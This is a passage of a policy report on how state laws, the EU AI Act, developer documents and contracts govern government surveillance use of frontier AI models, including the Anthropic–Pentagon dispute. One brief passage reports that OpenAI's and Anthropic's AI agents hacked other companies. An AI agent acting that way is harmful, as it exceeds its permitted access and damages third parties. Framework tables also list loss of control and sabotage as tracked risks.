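A state's own agencies have no such immunity from its legislature, and cities have only limited autonomy under state constitutions. California already regulates police use of AI directly. SB 524, another 2025 law that Latham & Watkins summarise, requires law enforcement agencies to disclose when AI has written all or part of an official report, and to keep the first draft and an audit trail. New York and Illinois could remove the word "nongovernmental" from their frontier laws, but that would affect only public bodies that train frontier models. A police force that buys access to a model would still have no duties under those laws.

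### Colorado puts duties on the user

Colorado regulates the organisation that uses an AI system as well as the one that supplies it. Its original AI Act covered "high-risk" systems, but in May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

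Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to automated systems that materially influence a "consequential decision". The deployer must tell people that it uses such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role and how to request further details, including the system's name, its developer and the sources of personal data. These details could reveal a supply chain that an integrator would otherwise hide, but only to the person affected.

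Colorado also deals with integrators more clearly than the frontier laws do. A company counts as a developer if it substantially modifies a general tool so that the tool becomes a covered decision system. The original developer no longer has a developer's duties if an unaffiliated company changed the system's intended use.

The law mostly does not cover surveillance, because it applies to consequential decisions, which concern education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. A police force's decision to stop or detain someone falls outside those categories. The law would cover an agency's decision to cut off a person's benefits because of a profile, if it binds that agency.

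It is unclear whether Colorado's AI law applies to government agencies. It defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", which plainly includes a contractor that decides benefit claims. The law covers public benefits, and that would achieve little if the agencies that grant them were exempt. But "doing business" is an odd way to describe a welfare department, and the attorney general enforces the law through a consumer protection statute, which also suggests that it is aimed at companies. Intergovernmental immunity would protect a federal agency either way.

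Colorado legislators also considered regulating police surveillance directly in 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* describes three bills to restrict police access to potentially identifying data. One would have barred government bodies from obtaining historical location records from licence-plate readers. Legislators postponed all three indefinitely.

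## What European Union law asks of model providers and public authorities

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, regulates both the developer of a model and the public authority that uses it. The developer must document the model, assess its risks and report serious incidents. An authority that uses a product built on the model for certain sensitive purposes must assess the effects on people's rights and register the use. Police and migration authorities have these duties too, but the public can see almost none of what they file.

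The Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models from AI systems, the finished products that contain them. Whoever puts a model or system on the market is its "provider". In a typical supply chain, the developer is the provider of the model, the integrator is the provider of the system, and the agency is the "deployer".

### What developers document, and who reads it

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires any developer that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation, inform integrators about the model's capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. These duties apply wherever the developer is based.

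Article 55 adds duties for models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws, so the presumption covers every frontier model. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, marketing or use, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

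The Code of Practice of July 2025 turns these duties into procedures. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Developers that sign the Safety and Security chapter write a safety framework, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains. Before releasing a model, they also send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes this report as an account of the risks the developer identified, its analysis and its safeguards.

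| Document | Who receives it | What it covers about use |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Intended tasks, usage policy, methods of distribution |
| Information for integrators | Companies that build systems on the model | Intended tasks, usage policy, capabilities and limits |
| Summary of training content | The public | Nothing |
| Safety framework and Model Report | AI Office in full, the public sometimes in summary | Past and expected uses of the model, in general terms |
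| Serious incident reports | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The use that led to the incident |

The public receives the least information. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a developer publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. A European reader may learn more from the framework that California requires the same company to publish.

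None of these documents has to name the developer's government customers. Article 91 lets the AI Office demand any additional information it needs to check a developer's compliance, so it could ask for the names, but it would have to keep the answer confidential.

The EU also has a clearer rule than the American states on integrators that fine-tune a model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only in exceptional cases. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests checking whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that threshold is more than 50,000 times the computing power of the modest fine-tuning job calculated earlier.

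### Is surveillance a systemic risk?

The EU's definition of systemic risk is far broader than the American definition of catastrophic risk and sets no minimum for casualties or financial damage. Under the definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale along the supply chain. Foreseeable harm to fundamental rights can count as such an impact. The EU's Charter makes privacy and the protection of personal data fundamental rights, so mass profiling is the kind of harm the definition covers, though it would still have to meet the other conditions.

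The Code treats risks to fundamental rights less strictly than the dangers covered by American frameworks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they first list possible risks from five broad types, one of which is fundamental rights, and then decide which risks on the list are systemic for their model.

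A developer has a fair argument for dropping the surveillance risk at that point. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Older and cheaper models can also summarise location records and social media posts, so the developer could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced ones. The AI Office could reply that only recent models are good at linking scattered records about millions of people accurately and without an analyst. It could add that one model can reach dozens of agencies through hosts and integrators.

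Most developers will probably not identify surveillance as a systemic risk, but they must at least consider risks to fundamental rights and describe in the Model Report how they decided which were systemic. The AI Office can then challenge their reasoning, which California does not require developers to explain.

Incident reporting could bring surveillance to the AI Office's attention even if the developer never assessed it. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes any incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. The Code gives developers 15 days to report such a breach after learning that their model was involved, compared with two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If a court ruled that a police force's use of a model for profiling had violated data protection law, the model's developer might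 have to report it. The definition mentions malfunctions separately, which suggests that an incident does not require one, though the developer could object that a product working as its buyer intended is not an "incident".

### What public authorities must assess and register

An authority's duties depend mainly on whether the product it uses is "high-risk". Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including several in policing and migration control. A product for a listed use may not count as high-risk if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, such as extracting addresses from warrants, but it always counts if it profiles people. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) warns in *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* that the Act's broad definitions could create loopholes. The report is based on interviews with developers, sellers and users of AI.

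Before first using a high-risk product, a public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists what it covers:

- the process in which the authority will use the product, and for how long and how often;
- the groups of people it is likely to affect and the specific risks to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the authority will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

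The public authority sends the results to a national regulator (a market surveillance authority). Article 27 does not require the regulator to approve the assessment or the public authority to publish it. In similar cases, the public authority can reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the product's provider. An integrator could therefore write much of the assessment once and offer it to every police force that buys the product.

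Both the integrator and the public authority must register in an EU database. The European Commission has put a pilot version online, the *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, and describes the register as open to the public except for some security-relevant systems. That exception covers most of the uses relevant to this report. Under *Article 49*, as published by the Commission, entries for biometrics, policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and designated national authorities can read.

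Entries in the closed section also contain less information. Annex VIII of the Act requires most public authorities to include summaries of their rights and data protection assessments, but police and migration authorities give only their own details, those of the person filing the entry and a link to the product's entry. The integrator can leave out the description of the data the product uses and how it works. Neither the open nor the closed section has a field for the general-purpose model inside the product, so a regulator would have to ask which developer's model a police force was using.

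Regulators can ask for documentation directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and is known as the Digital Omnibus, lets equality bodies and other rights watchdogs obtain it through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work.

Article 26 adds duties for users of high-risk products. An authority must assign trained people to oversee the product, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it is missing from the database. The authority must also report serious incidents to the integrator and the regulator, but police can withhold sensitive operational data.

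The AI Act gives people a right to know when a high-risk product helped make a decision about them. When the police use such a product, however, the Act applies the EU's directive on data protection in law enforcement, which lets member states delay or restrict this notice to protect an investigation.

### Limits on biometric identification

Article 5 bans a few practices. The best known is real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, such as comparing faces on a street camera with a watchlist. Police may use it only to search for particular victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law allowing it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use, within 24 hours if the case is urgent.

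These exceptions come with more transparency duties than most police uses of AI. The force must complete a rights impact assessment, register the system, and notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use. The Commission publishes yearly reports based on aggregated national figures.

The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, which Article 26 subjects to separate approval rules, or border checks outside law enforcement. It also does not cover phone locations, number plates or written posts, which are not biometric data. An agency can use all three to follow a person's movements without identifying a face. However, Article 5 would prohibit the integrator from indiscriminately scraping photographs from social media to build a face recognition database, whoever the customer is.

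### The national security exclusion

The Act does not apply to AI systems on the market or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. This exemption applies to any type of organisation, so it covers a contractor working for an intelligence service as well as the service itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* attributes the exemption partly to the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to the member states.

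Whether the Act applies to a dual-use product depends on each use. If an integrator sells one product for both intelligence and police work, its purpose is not exclusively national security, so the integrator must comply with the Act. The intelligence service can still use the product without complying itself. A product sold only to police also falls outside the Act when an intelligence service uses it for national security, according to the part of recital 24 that DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, reproduces. If the service then lends its version to police for ordinary investigations, the Act applies to that use. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on banned practices take the same approach.

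It is hard to decide what counts as national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice described it as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures, such as terrorism. The court distinguished this from fighting crime, even serious crime. Immigration enforcement and ordinary policing would not normally qualify, but a unit that handles both terrorism and irregular migration might claim that all its work qualifies. The agency makes that judgement first, and a regulator may never learn of a product that the agency has wrongly treated as exempt.

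The text of the Act mostly suggests that the exclusion in Article 2(3) does not cover the developer's duties. Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems", while the provisions on developers concern models, and the Act names the two separately when it sets out its scope. The exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6) expressly covers "AI systems or AI models", which suggests that legislators would have named models in Article 2(3) if they had meant to exclude them. On this reading, a developer must document a model and assess its systemic risks even if its only customer is an intelligence service.

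The opposite reading relies on the first sentence of Article 2(3), under which the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whichever organisation they entrust with the work. A company that trained a model solely for a defence ministry could argue that reporting on it to the AI Office would interfere with those powers. It could add that excluding the finished system makes little sense if the AI Office can still inspect the model inside it. The Commission's guidelines on banned practices do not settle this, because Article 5, which they interpret, concerns systems rather than models.

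The narrower reading of the exclusion seems better, at least for models that developers also sell commercially. These models have many uses outside national security, and having one secret customer is a weak reason to drop the duties that protect everyone else. The dispute therefore matters mainly for models made only for security customers.

Earlier case law also supports a narrow exclusion. In *Privacy International* (2020), the Court of Justice held that EU law applied when Britain required telecoms companies to hand over bulk data to its intelligence agencies. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an essay on the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog, argues that the Act's exclusion conflicts with the court's previous rulings. A future judgment could narrow the exclusion, but until then agencies and their suppliers can rely on it as written.

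The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its own convention on AI in 2024. Parties do not have to apply it to activities "related to" protecting their national security interests. This wording is looser than the AI Act's "exclusively", so the convention could exempt a dual-use programme that the Act still covers. The convention states that these national security activities must still comply with international law, including human rights obligations. It excludes national defence altogether.

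### What applies in December 2026

The rules for developers are in force, while most of those for public authorities are not. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Bans in Article 5, including real-time biometric identification | 2 February 2025 |
| Developers' duties for models new to the market | 2 August 2025 |
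| Commission's enforcement powers over models | 2 August 2026 |
| Developers' duties for models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk duties for uses in Annex III, including rights impact assessments | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for public authorities' older systems | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The duty to register under Article 49 formally took effect in August 2026 because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so an authority can plausibly argue that it has nothing to register until December 2027.

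The longer delay for older systems could matter more. A product already on the market in December 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly before then. The Omnibus's recitals extend this grace period to later copies of the same product, so an integrator that sells one copy in time can keep selling it to other police forces. Cloud hosts make it easy for integrators to switch the model inside a product, so whether a switch counts as a significant change will be important.

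The Commission can already evaluate developers' models, restrict the models' access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could also recall models in extreme cases, Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

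The first test of these powers concerns hacking. The AI Office began looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies, as Constantin reported in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. By 4 December, both companies were expected to face EU investigations, according to the Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026).

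The Commission's powers over models do not extend to the public authorities that use them. National regulators supervise those authorities. This is true even when the AI Office supervises a finished product because the same company made both the product and the model. Each member state decides whether its regulators can fine public bodies.

### The test case in a member state

If a member state's migration authority and one of its city police forces bought the profiling product, the national security exclusion would cover neither purchase. Because the product profiles people, the exemption for narrow tools would not apply either, but the product would still have to match a use in Annex III to count as high-risk. For the migration authority, assessing who might be in the country unlawfully would qualify, while compiling general profiles of residents, most of them citizens, is less certain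 to. For the police, the list covers profiling to detect, investigate or prosecute crimes but does not mention preventing them. A force that profiled a whole city before suspecting anyone might argue that its use was preventive and therefore not covered, but that argument would fail if the product's intended purpose included investigations.

If the product is high-risk, both authorities will eventually have to assess its effects on rights and register it in the closed section of the database. If they started using it in December 2026 and its design did not change significantly, they could wait until August 2030 to do so. Data protection law already applies, and its tests of necessity and proportionality would make it hard to justify collecting purchased location records on 10 million people without grounds to suspect them. The developer would have to give the AI Office its usual documentation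 on the model, but the AI Act would not require the developer or the authorities to tell the public about the profiling.

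## What developers' published documents say about government use

US state laws make more of a developer's documents public than EU law does. They require developers to publish transparency reports and safety frameworks. Developers also publish usage policies and threat reports (accounts of users they have banned for abuse), largely voluntarily. All of these documents contain more information about what customers are allowed to do with the models than about what any government agency is doing with them.

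### The transparency report

Section 22757.12(c)(1) of California's act requires every frontier developer to publish seven items when it releases a frontier model: the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages, its types of output, its intended uses, and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on those uses. A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps it took under its safety framework.

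The words "generally applicable" matter most for government customers. On the plain text, the report has to include a rule that binds everyone but not an exception for one agency, because the exception applies only to that agency and lifts a restriction. A developer that bans location tracking and then signs a contract letting one agency do it can still state the ban in its report without mentioning the contract. A critic could argue that a ban with enough exceptions is no longer generally applicable, but the act sets no threshold.

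The duty to state intended uses has no such limit. If a developer builds a model partly for intelligence analysis, that is an intended use even if only three agencies need it. But the act sets no standard for how specific the description must be. For a model on general sale, "writing, coding and analysis" would probably meet the requirement, and "analysis" could include much surveillance work.

Anyone can use the contact mechanism to ask the developer questions, such as whether a particular police force has access to the model, but the act does not require the developer to answer.

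### What redactions reveal

A developer may redact required information to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The act doesn't require an official to approve redactions in advance or specify who may see the unredacted information. The Attorney General, who enforces the act, could presumably demand it in an investigation.

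A redaction notice can be evidence of government use. If a developer discloses that it has withheld part of a model's intended uses on national security grounds, readers learn that a sensitive use exists and can ask the developer or their legislators about it.

Readers can infer much less from the absence of redactions. Developers need to redact only what they would otherwise have to publish, so a company with large intelligence contracts could publish a complete report that mentions none of them.

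### Models made only for governments

A government-only model should be easier to spot, because its intended uses are government uses. The best-known example is Anthropic's Claude Gov, a set of models that a company representative told Gizmodo it had developed specifically for the intelligence community. When Anthropic announced the models in June 2025, it said they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. It did not publish a system card for them at the time, and none seems to have appeared since.

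California's act did not require a public report at the time, because it took effect in January 2026. If Anthropic has since delivered a new or substantially modified frontier model to an agency, it would normally have to publish a report, though the report could be heavily redacted. OpenAI's ChatGPT Gov, also launched in 2025, instead gave agencies a more secure way to use models that OpenAI had already released and documented, so the ordinary system cards covered them.

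### Safety frameworks

OpenAI (2026) published its current safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May. It serves as both the framework California requires and the public summary of the company's framework under the EU's Code of Practice.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Frontier Compliance Framework. When Anthropic announced it in December 2025, it listed the risks as cyber offence, weapons threats, and sabotage and loss of control by AI. Anthropic's later description adds harmful manipulation.

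The table compares these two with Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework, all in their 2025 versions. "CBRN" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

| Developer | Version | Risks tracked | Closest category to surveillance or repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | December 2025, with a later addition | Cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control, harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
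| OpenAI | May 2026 | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Harmful manipulation, including campaigns to "undermine democratic processes" |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Harmful manipulation |
| Meta | February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | None |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | CBRN, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | None |
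| xAI | August 2025 | Malicious use, mainly for weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control | None |

None of the six developers tracks surveillance, repression or concentration of power as a risk in its own right. Harmful manipulation covers only part of what a repressive government might do. OpenAI defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. That definition would cover a government's use of a model to flood its critics with propaganda, but not its use of the model to identify them.

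OpenAI's approach to manipulation also weakens the argument that developers can't include surveillance in their frameworks because no laboratory test can measure it. The company calls its work on manipulation exploratory, has not settled on risk tiers for it, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Surveillance could be included on the same basis. However, the EU's Code requires developers to assess manipulation but not surveillance, which suggests that regulators' demands influence which risks developers list at least as much as ease of measurement does.

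OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more selective. It tracks three areas of capability, which the AI news site The Decoder lists as biological and chemical applications, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The harm from surveillance would be hard to measure. It might also fail the last requirement because it usually builds up slowly, although a wrongful deportation may be impossible to reverse.

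California's duty to comply covers only a developer's statutory framework, so the state could not ordinarily use it to enforce a limit on surveillance that the developer had promised in a voluntary policy. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, now in its third version, as voluntary, and OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

A large developer must also publish any material change to its statutory framework, with a justification, within 30 days. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, as *Trust but Verify* points out, but more detail about catastrophic risk would not make them cover surveillance.

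### What usage policies forbid

Usage policies deal with surveillance directly. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, has a section on surveillance, censorship and law enforcement. It forbids customers to use Anthropic's models to:

- target or track people without their consent by monitoring their location, movements, online activities or associations;
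- make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest, charge or sentence;
- carry out predictive policing or facial recognition;
- compile dossiers on people in order to harass or surveil them;
- build or improve tools for any prohibited surveillance.

Anthropic's tracking ban includes "analysis of previously collected data". Without that wording, agencies that buy location records could argue that a model reading old data isn't tracking anyone. In an older version, Anthropic prohibited covert tracking and gathering information to target people, but did not state that this included analysing stored records. Anthropic's separate guidance, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, applies similar limits to AI agents that monitor people's online activities or movements.

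These rules apply throughout the supply chain, including to customers who reach Claude through a cloud host and to end users of an integrator's product. Police can still use the models for legal research, and anyone can use them to analyse aggregated or anonymised data unless the purpose is prohibited.

Anthropic allows an agency to use Claude to recommend an individual's immigration or asylum status if a qualified person reviews the recommendation and the individual is told that AI was involved. The agency does not have to name Anthropic or the model, so the individual may not know whose model it used.

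Other developers have generally published shorter or more flexible rules on surveillance. In 2025 OpenAI's policy restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which, as Gizmodo pointed out, might allow monitoring that the law authorises. A revision that October banned real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, and predictions of crime based solely on profiling. It also barred national security and intelligence uses that OpenAI had not reviewed and approved, but did not list the agencies that had obtained approval.

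Google's policy for generative AI, as revised in December 2024, prohibits tracking or monitoring people without their consent, but Google may make exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services also prohibits ongoing surveillance and persistent tracking without consent. xAI's policy of January 2025 forbade violations of privacy but did not mention surveillance. Meta's licence for its Llama models barred military and espionage uses, but in November 2024 the company announced that US national security agencies and their contractors could use the models.

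Developers can withdraw broad pledges. In 2018 Google listed applications of AI that it would not pursue, including surveillance technology that violates "internationally accepted norms". In February 2025 it replaced the list with a more general commitment to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Critics lost a public statement they could compare the company's contracts with, though the change did not by itself alter the rules for Google's customers. If California's law had been in force and the pledge had been part of a framework under it, Google would have had to publish a justification for the change.

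### Published exceptions for governments

Anthropic's usage policy allows the company to "tailor use restrictions" for certain governmental customers if it judges that the contract and other safeguards adequately limit the potential harm. The policy's surveillance ban may therefore not apply to every government customer in the same way.

The December 2025 version of Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* allowed carefully selected government entities to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis where the law permitted it. The restrictions on domestic surveillance, censorship, weapons, disinformation and malicious cyber operations remained. In its original announcement, Anthropic listed combating human trafficking and identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns as examples of permitted work.

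Anthropic also listed what it considers before granting an exception: whether its models suit the task, the agency's legal powers, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, the agency's willingness to keep talking to the company, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under. The list does not show which agencies have passed or how Anthropic judged them. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower level of protection than Anthropic was then using for its most capable models.

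Anthropic's ban on domestic surveillance led it to turn down requests in 2025 from contractors working with federal law enforcement, according to a Semafor report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic restricts surveillance use of Claude models, fueling tensions in Washington*. The restrictions affected the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE, and frustrated the Trump administration. The Decoder noted that the policy left room for interpretation.

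The refusals are better evidence than the policy alone, because they show the company giving up business to apply its rule. But the public learned of them from journalists, and the contractors could presumably try other developers. Negotiated contracts may also allow more or less than the published exceptions do.

If the developer in the test case had rules like Anthropic's, the profiling would breach its usage policy in both versions, because the product tracks people through stored records and compiles dossiers for surveillance. An exception for foreign intelligence would not cover the immigration agency or the city police. But either customer could have negotiated an unpublished exception, which the developer would not have to disclose in its transparency report or safety framework. A reader could therefore learn the developer's general rules without being able to tell whether they applied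 to this sale.

### Threat reports

Developers' threat reports contain some of their most concrete published accounts of surveillance. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts, probably based in China, that had used ChatGPT to help with the code and sales material for a surveillance tool. The users claimed that the tool monitored social media for calls to protest in Western countries and sent its findings to Chinese authorities. The tool appeared to run at least partly on Llama, whose weights anyone could download, so OpenAI saw the planning and sales pitch but not the monitoring itself.

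In October 2025 OpenAI described further banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government entities. One user had asked for help planning a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. This method resembles the one in the test case.

These reports show that developers can describe a surveillance project in some detail without publishing a user's whole account history. However, they cover only violations that the developer detects and chooses to publicise. If a contract permits an agency to do similar work, the developer has no violation to report. It also has a commercial reason to protect a paying customer's confidentiality, which it does not have for a banned user in a country where it offers no service. The Chinese cases therefore do not suggest that developers would publicise a contracted agency's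 work in the same way.

Readers can learn even less about individual users from enforcement statistics. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. It can ban accounts for breaching its commercial terms or regional restrictions as well as its usage policy, so the total doesn't show the number of surveillance cases. The same publication covers how Anthropic handles legal requests, which authorities make to get information from the company. The number of these requests would not show how many agencies use Claude.

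### How much developers disclose about use

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of an academic project, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens after a model's release. One of them is for disclosing the five largest government contracts for the use of a company's main model.

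Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then contest their scores.

The average downstream score was 17.8 out of 36, but companies scored much higher on indicators about their rules than on those about actual use. The table gives the share of available points that six large US developers earned in three groups of indicators. The "impact" group covers who uses a model and in which products, and includes the question about government contracts.

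| Developer | Usage policy | Usage data | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 100% | 60% | 29% |
| Google | 80% | 0% | 29% |
| Meta | 40% | 0% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| xAI | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 69% | 25% | 29% |

A company could earn the point on the government question without listing its contracts. Wan and colleagues also gave credit to companies that said they lacked the information and named whoever held it, and generally to companies that clearly stated that a contract prohibited disclosure. Amazon and xAI scored nothing on impact, so they did not meet even this looser standard.

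The researchers gathered their evidence in mid-2025, before California's transparency reports became compulsory. Those reports may raise later scores on risk assessment, but probably not on government contracts. Microsoft and Nvidia, which supply AI to governments, declined to take part. One unnamed company argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for businesses that sell mainly to other organisations.

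The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but stricter and different questions may explain part of the drop. The fall in participation is a clearer sign of declining cooperation. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. IBM and the business software company Writer each earned 86% of the points for impact, which shows that companies selling to large organisations can disclose far more than most developers in the table do.

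## Limits on use written into government contracts

A usage policy limits a government customer only if the contract keeps it in force. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over two restrictions that Anthropic wanted to keep. Their dispute is the best-documented test so far of whether a supplier can limit government use of AI by contract.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two refusals

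Judge Rita Lin described the US government's use of Anthropic's Claude in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not at first treat these restrictions as a security risk, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

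In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept an all-lawful-uses term, which would let the department and its contractors use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an all-lawful-uses term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

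Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for the two refusals in Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary but that current models were too unreliable to run them, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, and argued that where it was legal, this was only because the law had not caught up with AI.

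Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and called the two threats contradictory, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that Claude was essential to it.

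By then the gap between Anthropic and the Pentagon was fairly small. According to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*, which draws on reports in *The Atlantic* and *The New York Times*, the Pentagon had offered to promise not to use Claude for either purpose, but with qualifiers such as "as appropriate". It later dropped the qualifiers but still wanted to analyse bulk data on Americans, such as GPS coordinates and credit card transactions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, said Anthropic's wording would have stopped the department's employees from searching LinkedIn. A broad ban on collecting public information could have had that effect, so both accounts may be partly right.

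### The ban and the two designations

On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The government's lawyers later described a much narrower measure, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

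Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March under section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, a defence procurement provision, and section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in the federal district court in San Francisco and the section 4713 designation in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which alone can review designations under the 2018 act.

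### OpenAI's agreement beside Anthropic's request

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It published excerpts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added new wording on 2 March. The table compares the excerpts and the new wording with what Anthropic had wanted, including the request on public data reported in Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks*.

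| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI, 28 February | OpenAI, 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | No change announced |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
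| Purchased and public data | No bulk collection, including location, browsing and financial data from brokers | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking, including with purchased personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change announced |
| Intelligence work | Foreign intelligence allowed | Allowed under listed laws and directives | Pentagon intelligence agencies need a new agreement |

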